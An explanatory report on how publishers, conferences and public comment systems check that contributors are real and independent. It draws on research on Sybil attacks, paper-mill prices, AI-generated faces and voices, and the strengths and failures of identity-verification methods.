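# How editors, journals, conferences and public comment systems verify that contributors are real and independent

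## What a gatekeeper must establish about a contributor

A gatekeeper is any institution that decides whose work or opinions to admit, such as a journal, a conference, a preprint server, a newsroom or a public agency. Contributor verification is how a gatekeeper checks that the people who send it work or opinions are real, are who they say they are, and speak for themselves. Most gatekeepers never meet their contributors, and many check very little. According to *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* (2024), a discussion paper from STM, the trade association of scholarly publishers, most publishers ask for little more than a working email address before they let someone submit or review a paper.

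False contributors have got past such checks in several fields. Conferences have found fake reviewer profiles on OpenReview, a peer review platform. Magazines published articles by "Margaux Blanchard", a freelance journalist who seems never to have existed. The US government received millions of comments under false names when it consulted the public on net neutrality.

### Five questions

People who ask whether a contributor is "real" usually have several questions in mind at once:

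- Existence: is there a person behind the account?
- Identity: is it the person whose name and record the account carries?
- Uniqueness: does that person hold only one account?
- Qualification: does the person have the knowledge or standing that the role requires?
- Independence: does the person judge separately from the others, without hidden coordination or a stake in the result?

A conference needs to know all five things about a reviewer, but some gatekeepers need fewer. A public agency, for example, should not ask whether a citizen is qualified to comment.

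STM draws a simpler distinction, between trust in a user's identity and trust in what the user claims. It compares the first to the PIN that shows a bank card is yours and the second to your credit history. If forced to choose, STM would prefer a verified identity with no track record to an impressive record that nobody can tie to a person, because a verified identity at least gives the publisher someone to hold accountable. The distinction is useful, but it applies to one user at a time. A gatekeeper can't establish uniqueness or independence by examining a single account, however closely, because both depend on how accounts relate to one another.

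### Four kinds of false contributor

Some invented cases show why the questions need separate answers.

An author invents a soil chemist, Dr Ilse Varga, and suggests her as a reviewer for his paper. He makes up a portrait, a short list of publications and a free email address for this fabricated persona.

Impersonation is the use of a real person's name or record without consent. For example, someone might open an account in the name of Tomas Lindqvist, a real hydrologist who has never heard of the journal, and review papers as him. An editor who looked Lindqvist up would find that everything in his record is true.

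A landlord who dislikes a draft housing rule comments on it under her own name, then once more from each of eleven duplicate accounts. Her opinion is genuine, but the agency has counted it twelve times.

Finally, five researchers form a collusion ring by agreeing in a private chat to give one another's conference papers high scores. An identity check would not expose them, because each has a real name, a real job and only one account.

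| | Exists | Is who they say | Holds one account | Qualified | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated persona | No | No | Possibly | Record is invented | No, if the inventor has a stake |
| Impersonation | Yes | No | Possibly | Record belongs to someone else | Unknown |
| Duplicate accounts | One person does | On one account at most | No | Possibly | No |
| Collusion ring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | No |

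Real cases often mix these, since a person who wants twelve accounts has to fill them with invented or borrowed names. STM asked twelve publishers how often they came across various methods when they investigated fraud. Fake addresses from free email providers ranked first, dishonest people using their own addresses second, and stolen university accounts near the bottom. The order is rough because STM had invited educated guesses, but an identity check would have passed the people in second place. On social media, a search for people who do not exist would likewise miss the larger group, which is duplicate accounts. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), a proposal for proving personhood online, cites Meta's estimates that duplicates make up about a tenth of the accounts active on its services each month and false accounts only about 4%.

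### AI-written text is a separate matter

None of the five questions is about who or what wrote the words. A biochemist who writes poor English and has a language model redraft her paper is still a real, unique and qualified contributor. The inventor of Dr Varga may write her reviews himself. Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would then flag the biochemist's paper and pass Varga's reviews. If the journal treated that flag as a sign of a false contributor, the biochemist would be a false positive, an honest person whom a check wrongly accuses.

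Porcelli concedes that his scheme for proving that a person stands behind a web page cannot show whether a person or a machine wrote the page's content.

Publishers have rules about the text itself. *Project Rachel* (Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal, 2025) distinguishes AI-assisted writing, in which people use software to polish or extend their own ideas, from AI-generated writing, which a machine produces with minimal human involvement. The five largest academic publishers typically permit AI assistance but require a human author. A gatekeeper may well want to enforce such a rule, but that takes a different check from verifying that a contributor is real and independent.

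### The Sybil attack

Computer scientists have studied uniqueness through the problem of Sybil attacks, in which someone tries to gain influence in a system by entering it under many false identities. *The Sybil Attack* (John Douceur, 2002) introduced the term in work on peer-to-peer networks, which store copies of a file on several strangers' computers so that no single bad machine can destroy it. This precaution fails if the computers are really one machine. Peer review has the same weakness. A journal appoints three reviewers because one might be careless or biased, but the extra reviews add no protection if one person holds all three accounts.

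Douceur distinguishes entities, the actual machines or people, from the identities they present. Without a trusted authority, a participant can either test newcomers itself or let identities it has already accepted vouch for them. The only direct way to show that two identities belong to two entities is to set a task that one entity could not manage alone. His example is a puzzle in which the solver is given a random number y and must find x and z such that a scrambling function applied to x, y and z together gives a result ending in n zeros. Each extra zero doubles the work of solving the puzzle, while checking the answer takes one step.

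He then proves four things about what an attacker can do:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants, because the test has to be easy enough for the weakest to pass.
- If the tests do not all happen at the same moment, the number of false identities has no limit. The attacker passes one test and reuses the same resources for the next.
- If q accepted identities are enough to vouch for a newcomer, then q attackers, or fewer with the resources to pass as q, can admit as many invented newcomers as they like.
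- If honest participants run their tests at different times, even one weak attacker can obtain roughly as many identities as there are honest participants divided by q. With 1,000 honest participants and five vouchers per newcomer, that makes 200.

If each attacker can present g identities, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of bad identities tolerates only a fraction φ/g of bad entities. For example, a conference that can tolerate 10% of its reviewer accounts being dishonest can tolerate only 1% of its reviewers being dishonest if each dishonest reviewer runs ten accounts.

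A system without an authority can keep false identities out only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all the identities at once, and the number of participants required to vouch for an identity exceeds the number of attackers in the whole system. Douceur concludes that no large system can meet these conditions in practice. His model otherwise makes defense easier by assuming that messages always arrive and nobody can break the encryption.

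The proofs concern computers and do not apply exactly to journals or agencies, where the scarce resource is human time and money. But the conditions clearly fail there too. A journal admits accounts one by one over years, so a patient person can open one a month, and a paper mill (a business that sells fabricated papers, authorships or favourable reviews) has far more to spend than a doctoral student.

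Organizations other than certification companies can serve as the authority. Douceur points to systems that identified computers by their network addresses and so relied, perhaps without their designers noticing, on the body that assigns those addresses. He warns that a change made to such a mechanism for unrelated reasons can remove the protection. A journal that trusts university email addresses relies on universities in the same way. Addresses from a free email provider don't offer this protection, because anyone can open any number of accounts.

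Douceur does not explain how an authority should make sure that each person gets only one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that, in practice, someone has to do this manually or in person. Even a perfect authority would establish only that each person has one identity, so it would certify all five members of the collusion ring.

### What AI changed

Creating a false scholar or journalist used to take mostly labour. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, argue that this reliance on labour limited the scale and quality of online deception, and that AI loosens the limit by making false users cheaper to create and harder to tell from people. In Douceur's terms, the same budget now buys more identities. According to STM, paper mills could already build identities that held up under careful scrutiny, but only with considerable effort. A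 watch-list of known fakes is valuable because of that effort, which STM expected AI to reduce.

A convincing false contributor needs a name, which has always been easy to make up, as well as a photograph, a history, someone to answer letters and, for some gatekeepers, a voice or a face on a call.

A fake contributor used to need a real person's photograph, which an editor might trace with an image search. Earlier face generators removed that risk but gave the user little control over the result. A chatbot can now produce a portrait that fits the user's description. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT invent faces to match real photographs in details such as background, lighting and ethnicity, then adjusted the colour and sharpness so that image quality would not reveal which were synthetic.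 They showed 110 people 96 images each, half of them synthetic. Viewers classified 43% of the images correctly, which is worse than guessing, and recognised only about 20% of the synthetic faces.

In further experiments, Kramer and colleagues used images of celebrities. Viewers did no better than chance until the researchers placed two genuine, labelled photographs beside each image. Viewers then caught 56% of the synthetic images, up from 32%. This helps a little against impersonation, where genuine photographs of the victim exist, but not in a case like Dr Varga's, where nobody has a reference photograph.

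Brief training helps people spot AI-generated faces, but less than the detection rates suggest. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that untrained ordinary viewers spotted 31% of synthetic faces, and "super-recognisers", people with exceptional face recognition, spotted 41%. Separate groups trained for about five minutes on visible flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, spotted 51% and 64%. But when genuine faces wrongly rejected are also counted, ordinary viewers performed below chance without training and only at chance with it. An editorial office that relied on trained ordinary viewers would reject real and synthetic faces at about the same rate.

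A fraudster once had to spend years building a publication history or steal someone else's. Monperrus and colleagues built one in months for "Rachel So", an AI author whose papers described her as an AI scientist. Journals and preprint servers would not accept her, so the researchers put the papers on an ordinary web server, where Google Scholar indexed them. They also gave her a Scholar profile that did not mention she was an AI. The first paper appeared in March 2025. In August, *PeerJ Computer Science* invited her to review a manuscript, apparently unaware that she was not a person. This is a single case, and because the researchers declined the invitation, nobody knows whether a later check would have caught her.

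Keeping up a persona through a long correspondence used to require a human. The best evidence that a model can now do it is *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Interrogators exchanged text messages with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the human. The 284 participants, who were undergraduates and online workers, played 1,023 games. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang, and 36% of the time without that role. In a 15-minute version with 205 new participants, they picked GPT-5, in the same role, 59% of the time. Familiarity with chatbots did not reliably improve interrogators' accuracy.

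An editor exchanging emails with a contributor has no human alongside to compare them with, which favours a deceiver. But Jones and Bergen tested chat between strangers, which was mostly small talk. A hydrologist writing to a supposed hydrologist can ask harder questions and check the answers elsewhere.

Someone using a false identity once needed an accomplice to speak or appear on video for them, but can now use AI. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the speaker was the same. The median listener said yes for 83% of pairs that matched a real voice with its clone, against 11% for pairs of different but similar speakers. Clones may be less convincing to people who know the speaker well, a possibility raised in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, which tested only unfamiliar voices. In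 *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), viewers accepted about 27% of manipulated video clips as genuinely showing the person named, and rejected about 12% of the genuine ones. Video can also be faked live. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) ran real-time face swaps through a virtual camera on a single machine.

Holding a spoken conversation is harder for a machine than copying a voice. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, collected 2,968 judgments from 397 people who listened to short recorded dialogues. Listeners judged the nine voice systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English. Flat intonation and emotion mostly gave the systems away, while the content of their speech was close to human level. The systems date from 2025, and the gap may not last. While it does, a phone call is a reasonable test only for a persona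 that a model runs without human help, because a human fraudster can hold the conversation himself and use software to disguise his voice and face.

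## Deciding how much proof to ask for

To decide how much proof to ask for, a gatekeeper has to weigh what a false contributor could gain, and at which step, against the money and effort a check would take and the people it would shut out. Requiring a passport from every author would stop a lot of fraud, but it would also drive away many authors. Most journals ask only for an email address, which deters almost no one, honest or not.

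STM has worked through this choice for scholarly publishing. It followed its 2024 discussion paper with a Researcher Identity Verification Framework in March 2025. The announcement, STM's *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing*, calls it a draft for consultation, and each publisher decides whether to follow it. The framework has four parts:

- Risk assessment: the publisher works out how much harm a false identity could do, because journals and roles differ.
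- A range of methods: contributors can prove themselves in several ways, because no single way is open to everyone.
- Calibrated decisions: the publisher settles how much each kind of evidence is worth, because evidence is hard to interpret.
- Feedback: what the publisher learns from its checks and investigations goes back into the system.

STM also sets four principles. Inclusivity means that no legitimate researcher is excluded. Proportionality means that nobody has to make more effort than the context requires. Privacy means collecting little data and being open about its use. Feasibility means using simple, consistent, self-service steps that work at scale. These principles can conflict. For example, a passport check helps include researchers without a university post, but it collects sensitive data.

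STM recommends that publishers not accept an email address from a free provider as sufficient proof on its own. It also recommends that they use, and help to create, trust markers, which are entries that an employer, publisher or other organisation adds to a researcher's record at ORCID, a registry of researchers.

According to The Publication Plan's *Restoring trust in science* (2025), publishers should ask how confident they can be that a person is who they claim to be and has given genuine information. That confidence has to be high enough for whatever the person wants to do next. STM does not say how much proof is enough.

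### What a false contributor could gain, and where

Paper mills advertise their prices, so the gain from academic fraud is easier to estimate than most. Richardson, Hong and Abalkina (2026) collected 18,710 advertisements from seven mills for *BuyTheBy*. The median asking price was $788 for first authorship of an article and $420 for fifth. The medians for the first five places add up to about $3,000 per paper. Prices varied greatly between countries, and the most expensive place cost $5,631.

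A later revision of *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021) reports that one Russian paper mill claimed to have sold 5,961 authorship places by March 2022, a little over three years after it began advertising them.

How much a false identity helps such sales depends on the role it fills. An author who submits under a false name mainly avoids the consequences of being caught. A false co-author can lend a weak paper a respectable name. An author posing as a reviewer can recommend his own paper for acceptance, and a corrupt guest editor can accept a whole batch. Richardson and colleagues cite an investigation in which a paper mill offered an editor $3,000 for every paper accepted. At that rate, ten papers would earn the editor $30,000, enough to justify spending months creating a convincing false scholar.

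STM ranks the roles in much the same way. Corresponding authors need more trust than co-authors because they answer for the manuscript. Reviewers have a lot of power, but editors and guest editors have more because they make the decisions, potentially on many papers. When STM asked its twelve publishers which fraudulent actions were both common and serious, the leading answers were fake reviewers suggested by authors, fake content, fake reviews, fraudulent applications to become guest editors, and false co-authors. STM expects the order to differ between journals, since some subjects attract more fraud.

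Until co-authors and suggested reviewers sign in, they are only names the author has typed in. STM points out that a journal can also learn something about the author by checking them before then. A journal that looked into Dr Varga when her name first appeared would have had reason to doubt the man who suggested her.

A publisher that cannot check everyone should start with the roles where one false identity would do the most damage. In *Balancing Trust and Accessibility*, Andy Heard recommends piloting checks on reviewers and editors. Heard is a senior director at IEEE, an engineering society that publishes journals and conference papers.

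### What a check costs honest contributors

Unfortunately, reviewers are also the people a journal most needs to avoid annoying. Most are unpaid, and *ReviewerZero Joins the Silverchair Universe* (Hansen, 2026) reports that they accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024. *The unseen work that helps peer reviewers make a difference* (Eggleton, 2026) reports that IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, needs an average of 4.5 invitations to get one completed review, up from 2.3 in 2018. If an identity check made one in ten willing reviewers give up, that average would rise from 4.5 to 5.

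Authors have more reason to put up with a check, but STM warns that some would move to whichever journal requires the least. A journal that adds checks alone may therefore lose honest authors, so each journal has a reason to wait for the others. Heard suggests shared services, which would spread the expense and make the checks more consistent across publishers.

Publishers can also avoid repeating checks. STM proposes storing the result of each check and renewing it at intervals that depend on the kind of evidence. Publishers don't need to check a passport again for every review, but they do need to recheck a university post because it can end. Heard would separate verification from signing in, so that researchers could keep using a familiar login after proving their identity another way.

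Asking for proof also burdens the journal, because companies that check identity documents generally charge for each person and staff have to look into every doubtful result. STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026) draws on consultants' interviews with 18 experts from 13 organisations. It warns that too many false positives create unsustainable workloads, even though some large publishers now have integrity teams of more than 100 people. A society journal with two editors would be overwhelmed much sooner.

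### Why most flagged accounts may be honest

A check with low error rates can still flag mostly honest people. Suppose a journal has 20,000 accounts, of which 100 are false. Its check catches 90% of false accounts and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. It will flag 90 false accounts and 398 of the 19,900 honest ones, so only about 18% of the 488 flagged accounts are false. An editor who suspended all of them would suspend more than four honest accounts for every false one.

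This happens because honest accounts outnumber false ones by 199 to 1. A false account is 45 times as likely as an honest one to trigger the check (90% divided by 2%), so there are about 45 false accounts for every 199 honest ones among those flagged. With these error rates, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than about one account in 46 is false.

The journal could put the 488 flagged accounts through a second check with the same error rates. This would flag 81 of the 90 false accounts again but only about 8 of the 398 honest ones, so about 91% of the accounts that failed both checks would be false. But 19 false accounts would go undetected, up from 10. If the journal instead ran both checks on everyone and investigated any account that failed either, it would catch 99 of the 100 false accounts but also investigate 788 honest people.

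These figures for two checks assume that the checks err independently, meaning that an honest person who fails one is no more likely than other honest people to fail the other. This is often untrue. If the first check looks for a university email address and the second for a publication history, a self-taught naturalist with a first paper has neither and fails both for the same reason. If half of the 398 honest people fail again, 199 remain alongside the 81 false accounts, so only 29% of the accounts that fail both checks are false.

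The checks can also miss the same fraudsters. Someone who has taken over a professor's university account can use both the professor's email address and publication record to pass. A second check adds most when it relies on a different kind of evidence from a different source.

Nobody has a reliable count of false accounts at journals. *PS26 Recap* (Hansen, 2026) summarises a conference panel that said most estimates put the share of manuscripts raising genuine integrity concerns at 3% to 5%. That range covers every kind of misconduct, including by authors who use their own names, so it does not measure false identities. But applying a rate from that range to the 20,000 accounts shows how much the starting rate matters. If 4% of them were false, the same single check would be right about 65% of those it flagged.

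The arithmetic is another reason to check the riskiest roles first. If false identities are more common among people who apply to be guest editors than among co-authors, the same check will wrongly flag fewer honest people for each fraudster it finds among the applicants. It is also a reason to ask flagged contributors questions before taking any action against them.

A gatekeeper can learn its false positive rate by recording how many flagged people turn out to be honest, which is one use of STM's feedback. It is much harder to learn what share of false accounts a check misses, because the missed accounts look genuine.

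### When a false identity pays

A false identity pays when

p × G > C

where p is the chance of passing the checks, G is the gain from passing and C is the cost of the identity. A gatekeeper can lower p, raise C, or do both.

Tim Lloyd, a member of STM's working group who runs a company that sells identity and access software, argued in April 2026 that small frictions can be enough to deter paper mills, because the mills depend on cheap automated processes and even a little extra cost can make them unprofitable. He gives no figures, but prices from other sources allow a rough test of his claim.

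The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports what vendors charged, in the year to July 2025, to get a fake account past a text-message check. The average price was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan. The researchers attribute high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. Regulation can evidently make a fake account many times more expensive, but even $4.93 is very little compared with $3,000 for a paper.

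Suppose a false reviewer raises such a paper's chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points. The reviewer is then worth $600 to the mill, and a five-dollar obstacle makes no difference. Richardson and colleagues collected asking prices, not profits, and a mill has to pay for writing and often for publication. A mill with thin margins would be easier to hurt than this example suggests, but a five-dollar obstacle would probably still be too small.

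Small hurdles work better against people who create accounts in bulk and expect nearly all of them to fail. If one account in a thousand leads to a $3,000 sale, each account is worth $3 on average, so a check that costs $5 per account makes the business lose money. The same reasoning applies to fake public comments, because one extra comment is worth almost nothing.

Reuse weakens the effect, because an identity that costs $200 to build adds only $10 per paper if the mill uses it for twenty. Lloyd notes that some fraudulent identities have implausibly long publication lists because their owners use them as much as they can. Reuse also makes detection more valuable, since a journal that exposes such an identity and shares what it knows prevents its future use.

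Extra friction also does little against a stolen identity. The thief gets years of genuine history without building it, and a check that rewards a long record makes the account more useful to him. Dishonest people who act under their own names don't need to buy an identity, but the prospect of losing a job or a reputation may deter them. If L is the loss on being caught, the condition becomes p × G > C + (1 − p) × L, assuming for simplicity that everyone who fails a check suffers the loss. For the man behind Dr Varga, L may be only the trouble of inventing somebody else, which is why STM emphasizes accountability.

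AI makes it easier to pass checks that rely on the labour involved, so a check that deterred a paper mill three years ago may no longer do so, even though the journal has changed nothing. Checks that require something scarce, such as a passport or a post at a known university, should remain effective for longer.

Honest reviewers make a similar calculation, and they gain far less from passing. A mill can learn a tedious procedure once and repeat it for hundreds of accounts, while a reviewer has to learn it for one unpaid report. Steps that only add effort could easily drive away more reviewers than fraudsters. STM advises asking for information that only trustworthy people can provide. A professor needs only seconds to click a link sent to her university inbox, but a fraudster first has to get access to such an inbox.

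Even a well-chosen check may only move the fraud elsewhere. The Cambridge researchers found that vendors can register a fake Facebook account in one country for use in another, so high prices in Japan do not protect users there from accounts registered abroad. Similarly, a paper mill can send its papers to a journal that still accepts any email address.

### Whom stricter checks shut out

Fake addresses from free email providers topped STM's survey. STM acknowledges that requiring a confirmed institutional identity from everyone would be a defence, but argues in the same paper that publishers must not exclude people who cannot meet such a requirement.

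Many genuine researchers cannot or do not use an institutional email address. Independent scholars and citizen scientists have no institution, and some small organisations do not give their researchers an inbox. Others have a university address but prefer a personal one that they can keep when they change jobs. Signing in through a university is common in Europe and the US, but many institutions elsewhere lack the technology. A check on publication history may pass an unaffiliated scholar but flag a doctoral student who has not published yet. STM objects on principle to relying on affiliation, since it holds that a paper from an established institution should carry no more weight than one from an unaffiliated author.

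These people also account for most of the false positives. The 2% in the example above is an average, and the rate could easily be near zero for professors at large universities and one in five for independent scholars. A gatekeeper should therefore measure the rate separately for the groups it is most likely to wrongly flag.

Some contributors can prove who they are but would be in danger if the proof leaked. A researcher who documents abuses by her own government may reasonably refuse to send a journal a scan of her passport, even if the journal promises to publish her work under a pseudonym. The journal can best protect her by not collecting the scan.

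The usual reply is to offer several ways to verify identity. Lloyd insists that early-career, unaffiliated and technically limited researchers must have equivalent ways to verify themselves, or publishers will replace an integrity problem with an exclusion problem. Someone without a university address might show trust markers from previous publishers, have a company check an identity document, or find an established colleague to vouch for them. STM's last resort is for staff to contact the person directly.

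This answers much of the objection, but equivalence is hard to achieve, because a fraudster can choose the easier route. If he has a 5% chance of getting through a university sign-in and a 40% chance of getting through a hurried phone call, a journal that accepts either gives him a 40% chance. A more rigorous phone call could make the two equally hard to cheat, but then the independent scholar waits two weeks for something the professor did in seconds. The routes also prove different things, since a passport shows nothing about its holder's research. STM left open which alternatives would suit people with neither an affiliation nor earlier work that anyone can verify, and whether checking government documents is appropriate.

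A journal can reduce the problem by asking for less proof when less is at stake. An unknown author's paper still has to get through peer review, so the journal can accept weak proof of identity and read the paper carefully. That safeguard doesn't work for an unknown guest editor, who would be running the review. Someone who is refused that role because they cannot yet prove who they are loses an opportunity, but they can still submit papers.

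### What publishers have adopted so far

In April 2026, a year after STM proposed the framework, Lloyd wrote that "relatively little has changed". Most editorial platforms still accepted personal email addresses as proof of identity. He blamed the industry's slowness and its dependence on a few software providers, whose smaller customers cannot upgrade their systems themselves. Editors are busy, and they can already buy many tools that check a paper's content. Other ideas, such as relying on trust markers or identity documents, still need testing.

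STM's 2026 report on publishers' practices is more positive, though the two accounts are compatible. More than 7,000 journals collect ORCID iDs, which identify individual researchers, and some publishers require institutional email addresses. But anyone can register an ORCID iD, so collecting one proves little unless the journal also checks who has confirmed the entries on the record.

In January 2026, *Digital Science and Silverchair partner to bring researcher identity and integrity screening* (Ellis, 2026) announced that ScholarOne, a submission system with more than 9,000 journal sites, would offer a tool that shows editors the publishing and collaboration histories of authors, reviewers and editors. In October, the company behind ScholarOne added ReviewerZero, which, according to Hansen's announcement, verifies authors' identities and affiliations at submission and checks reviewers for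 conflicts of interest when a journal invites them. Both announcements come from the companies selling the tools, and they show that the tools are available to journals but not how many journals use them.

A history check requires nothing from the contributor, so it doesn't drive reviewers away. It can expose an invented scholar whose past is missing or implausible. But it would not catch anyone impersonating Tomas Lindqvist, whose record is genuine.

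Other software makers are moving cautiously towards asking contributors for proof. ChronosHub's *Trust Through Verification* (2025), a presentation by a publishing-software company, proposes starting with optional verification and letting authors keep access to their drafts even if they don't complete it. The company concedes that the effect on research integrity "is still a hypothesis". An optional check can show how many honest authors are willing and able to complete it, but not how well it stops fraud, because fraudsters can decline it.

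## What each kind of proof shows and where it fails

According to STM's framework, a check can show up to three things about a contributor: that they are who they say they are (individual identity), that they are a legitimate researcher (evidence of work), and that someone can impose consequences if they break the rules (accountability). The table applies these headings to the common methods, roughly from weakest to strongest, and assumes that nobody has cheated the check.

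| Method | Individual identity | Evidence of work | Route to accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free email address, confirmed by a link | None | None | Almost none |
| Institutional email address | Fair | Weak, since students and office staff have them too | Through the institution |
| Login through the employer | Good, if the employer passes on the name | Some, if it passes on the role | Through the employer's records |
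| ORCID iD without trust markers | None | Only the holder's own claims | Almost none |
| ORCID iD with trust markers | Depends on who added them | Good | Through the organisations that added them |
| Publication record tied to the account | Fair | Good | Through the person's reputation |
| Phone or video call | Fair, if the gatekeeper found the number itself | Some, if the caller asks about the work | Weak |
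| Government document with a live selfie | Strong | None | Strong |
| Vouching | As good as the voucher's knowledge | As good as the voucher's knowledge | Through the voucher, if vouchers answer for mistakes |

The order is rough because the methods prove different things. None proves that contributors are independent, and none reveals duplicate accounts unless the gatekeeper also compares accounts with one another.

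### Email addresses

To confirm an email address, the journal's software sends it a link containing a long random code. Clicking the link returns the code to the journal and shows that the person registering can read mail sent to that address.

Confirming an email address stops people from registering with an address they don't control. An impostor could not use Tomas Lindqvist's real address, for example, but could open a free account in Lindqvist's name and confirm that. With a free account, the journal has no employer to contact if it later discovers the fraud, and it often can't find out who owned the inbox.

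Confirming an institutional address works the same way. It gives extra assurance because a university has already decided to give this person an inbox. STM notes that the university also has a record of the person's activity, which makes suspicious behaviour easier to trace. But the address doesn't show whether the person is a professor, a first-year student or someone in the finance office.

Some fraudsters register a web domain that looks like a university's and create email addresses on it. Publishers in STM's survey ranked this fourth among ten methods of deception. A journal can catch many lookalikes by comparing domains with a list of known institutions, although any such list will omit some small, genuine institutions. This check can't catch an address that a corrupt administrator at a real university has created for someone who doesn't exist. The publishers ranked that method last,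 but fake conference reviewers have also held institutional addresses.

### Logging in through an employer

Many universities let their staff use a university login on other organisations' websites, an arrangement known as federated identity. The journal sends the contributor's browser to the university's login page, where the contributor enters a password that the journal never sees. The university then confirms to the journal that the login succeeded, and it can include the person's name and role, such as staff, student or alumnus.

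A university login that comes with a name and a role is better evidence than an email address. But many universities withhold the name for privacy reasons, and not all pass on the role. The journal may then learn only that somebody with an account at the university has logged in, and universities give accounts to many people who are not active academics. The university records logins, so it can investigate if the journal reports a problem.

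Someone who steals a password can log in as its owner. Universities can defend against this by requiring a second step, such as approving the login on a phone. Codes sent by text message are weaker, because sophisticated attackers can intercept them. A second step doesn't help if the owner willingly approves a login for somebody else.

Sign-in buttons for Google or ORCID accounts look similar but offer much less assurance, since anyone can open such an account. Fake accounts of this kind ranked third in STM's survey.

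### ORCID records

If a journal lets authors type in an ORCID iD, they can enter someone else's. Requiring them to log in to ORCID shows that they control the record, but not who they are, since they could have registered under any name and listed jobs they never held.

Trust markers partly solve this. A university can add an entry confirming a job, a funder can confirm a grant, and a journal can confirm a paper or a review. The record shows which organisation made each claim, and STM advises publishers to check this before relying on the claim. A dishonest organisation could add false entries, but its name would be on them. ORCID can remove false data and end the membership of an organisation that knowingly makes false claims and refuses to correct them.

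Honest organisations can also add markers to a false person's record. Suppose a journal accepts Dr Varga as a reviewer based on a free email address and later adds her review to her ORCID record. The entry is accurate, since whoever holds the account did review for the journal. But a second journal that treats the entry as evidence that Varga exists is relying on a check the first journal never made, and more entries of this kind would not strengthen the evidence.

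Who added the markers therefore matters more than how many there are. A university has usually met an employee and checked their identity documents before paying them, while a journal may only have exchanged emails with a contributor.

### Publication records

Editors often look up a contributor's past work. Elsevier, a large publisher quoted by STM, encourages its editors to ask whether an author has written or reviewed for the journal before, or sits on its editorial board. The search requires nothing from the contributor, but it shows only that somebody of that name has done the work, so the editor still has to confirm that the account belongs to that person.

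An editor can write to the contact address printed in an earlier paper and ask whether its author sent the new one. In Lindqvist's case, the real hydrologist would receive the message and expose the impersonation. The editor can also look for papers that the journal or ORCID has already linked to the same account. STM adds that publishers should be cautious about an account created shortly before it was used, and that one with many years of history is less likely to be fraudulent, unless it has been stolen.

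A publication record can mislead even when the person and the papers are real. At the paper mills' median price for a fifth authorship, places on five papers would cost $2,100, and the buyer would be a real person with five real publications they hadn't worked on. Records can also be invented, as the case of the AI author Rachel So showed. An editor can learn more by reading two of the papers and asking the contributor about them than by counting them all.

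### Phone and video calls

Someone at the journal arranges a call, asks the contributor about their work and judges whether the answers fit the person they claim to be.

How much a phone call proves depends largely on who supplied the number. If the contributor did, the journal knows only that someone who answers that number can talk about the subject. If the editor finds the number in a university's directory, or asks the department to transfer the call, the university is in effect confirming that the person works there. The editor can then ask whether that person submitted the paper. This works even if the editor can't tell a real voice from a cloned one.

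Judging by eye whether a face on a screen is real is much less reliable. If an editorial office had the error rates from the deepfake experiment described earlier (27% of fakes accepted, 12% of genuine clips rejected) and video-called 1,000 contributors, ten of whom were using a false face, it would catch about seven of the ten and wrongly reject about 119 honest people. Only about 6% of the people it rejected would be frauds. The viewers in the experiment watched recorded clips, whereas an editor can interrupt and ask questions, so the real figures might be better. But that improvement would come from the questions, which the editor could ask without video.

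A call can also fail without any software, because a real person can answer the phone under an invented name.

### Identity documents with a live selfie

A company that verifies identity documents usually follows these steps:

1. The contributor photographs a passport, identity card or driving licence.
2. The company checks that the document looks genuine and has not expired. Some companies also read the chip in a passport, which holds a copy of the photograph and a digital signature from the issuing country.
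3. The contributor takes a selfie through a webcam or phone, and software tries to establish that a live person is in front of the camera.
4. The software compares the selfie with the photograph in the document.
5. The company sends the result to the gatekeeper, which does not need to see or keep the document.

Checking an identity document ties an account to a legal name, which gives the gatekeeper someone to hold responsible. It is also the only method in the table that can detect duplicate accounts with much confidence, but only if the company checks whether the same person has verified another account. Comparing document numbers is not enough, because one person may have both a passport and a driving licence.

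Each step can fail. The image of the document may be forged or generated. The document may also be genuine but stolen, with software making the thief's face resemble the owner's. Live face swaps can reach the company through a virtual camera, a program that passes altered video to other software as if it came from a webcam. An accomplice can also pass the check with a real document and their own face, then hand over the account.

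Having a person compare the selfie with the document would probably help only a little, as the experiment with celebrities' photographs suggested. If the document is false, the fraudster has also chosen its photograph. A passport chip is more useful here because its signature shows whether anyone has altered the photograph since the passport was issued.

The experiments with faces and video tested people, so verification software may do better or worse. A gatekeeper choosing a verification company should ask for its error rates on generated documents and live face swaps, including video fed directly into the software. It should also ask what share of honest people the software rejects, because software that rejected everyone would accept no fakes.

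### Bugcrowd's identity check

Bugcrowd runs bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders who report security flaws in their software. It now requires them to verify their identity before they report to most of the programmes it manages. According to Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity*, they must take a live selfie by webcam and upload a valid passport, identity card or driving licence. Those who have already verified themselves for payments or background checks don't have to do it again.

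Bugcrowd's reason for the document check was the volume of poor reports from new or "rotating" accounts. When it blocked or ignored one account, the same person could continue from another. The check is a sensible response, since people can't replace their faces and passports as easily as their email addresses. It doesn't improve the reports themselves, and a researcher who sends poor ones under her own name can continue until Bugcrowd penalises her, but the penalty will then be harder to escape.

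Bugcrowd announced the rule without figures on its effect, so the announcement is evidence that Bugcrowd found the check practical, but not that it worked. Judging its effect would require knowing how many poor reports arrived before and after the rule, and how many good researchers left.

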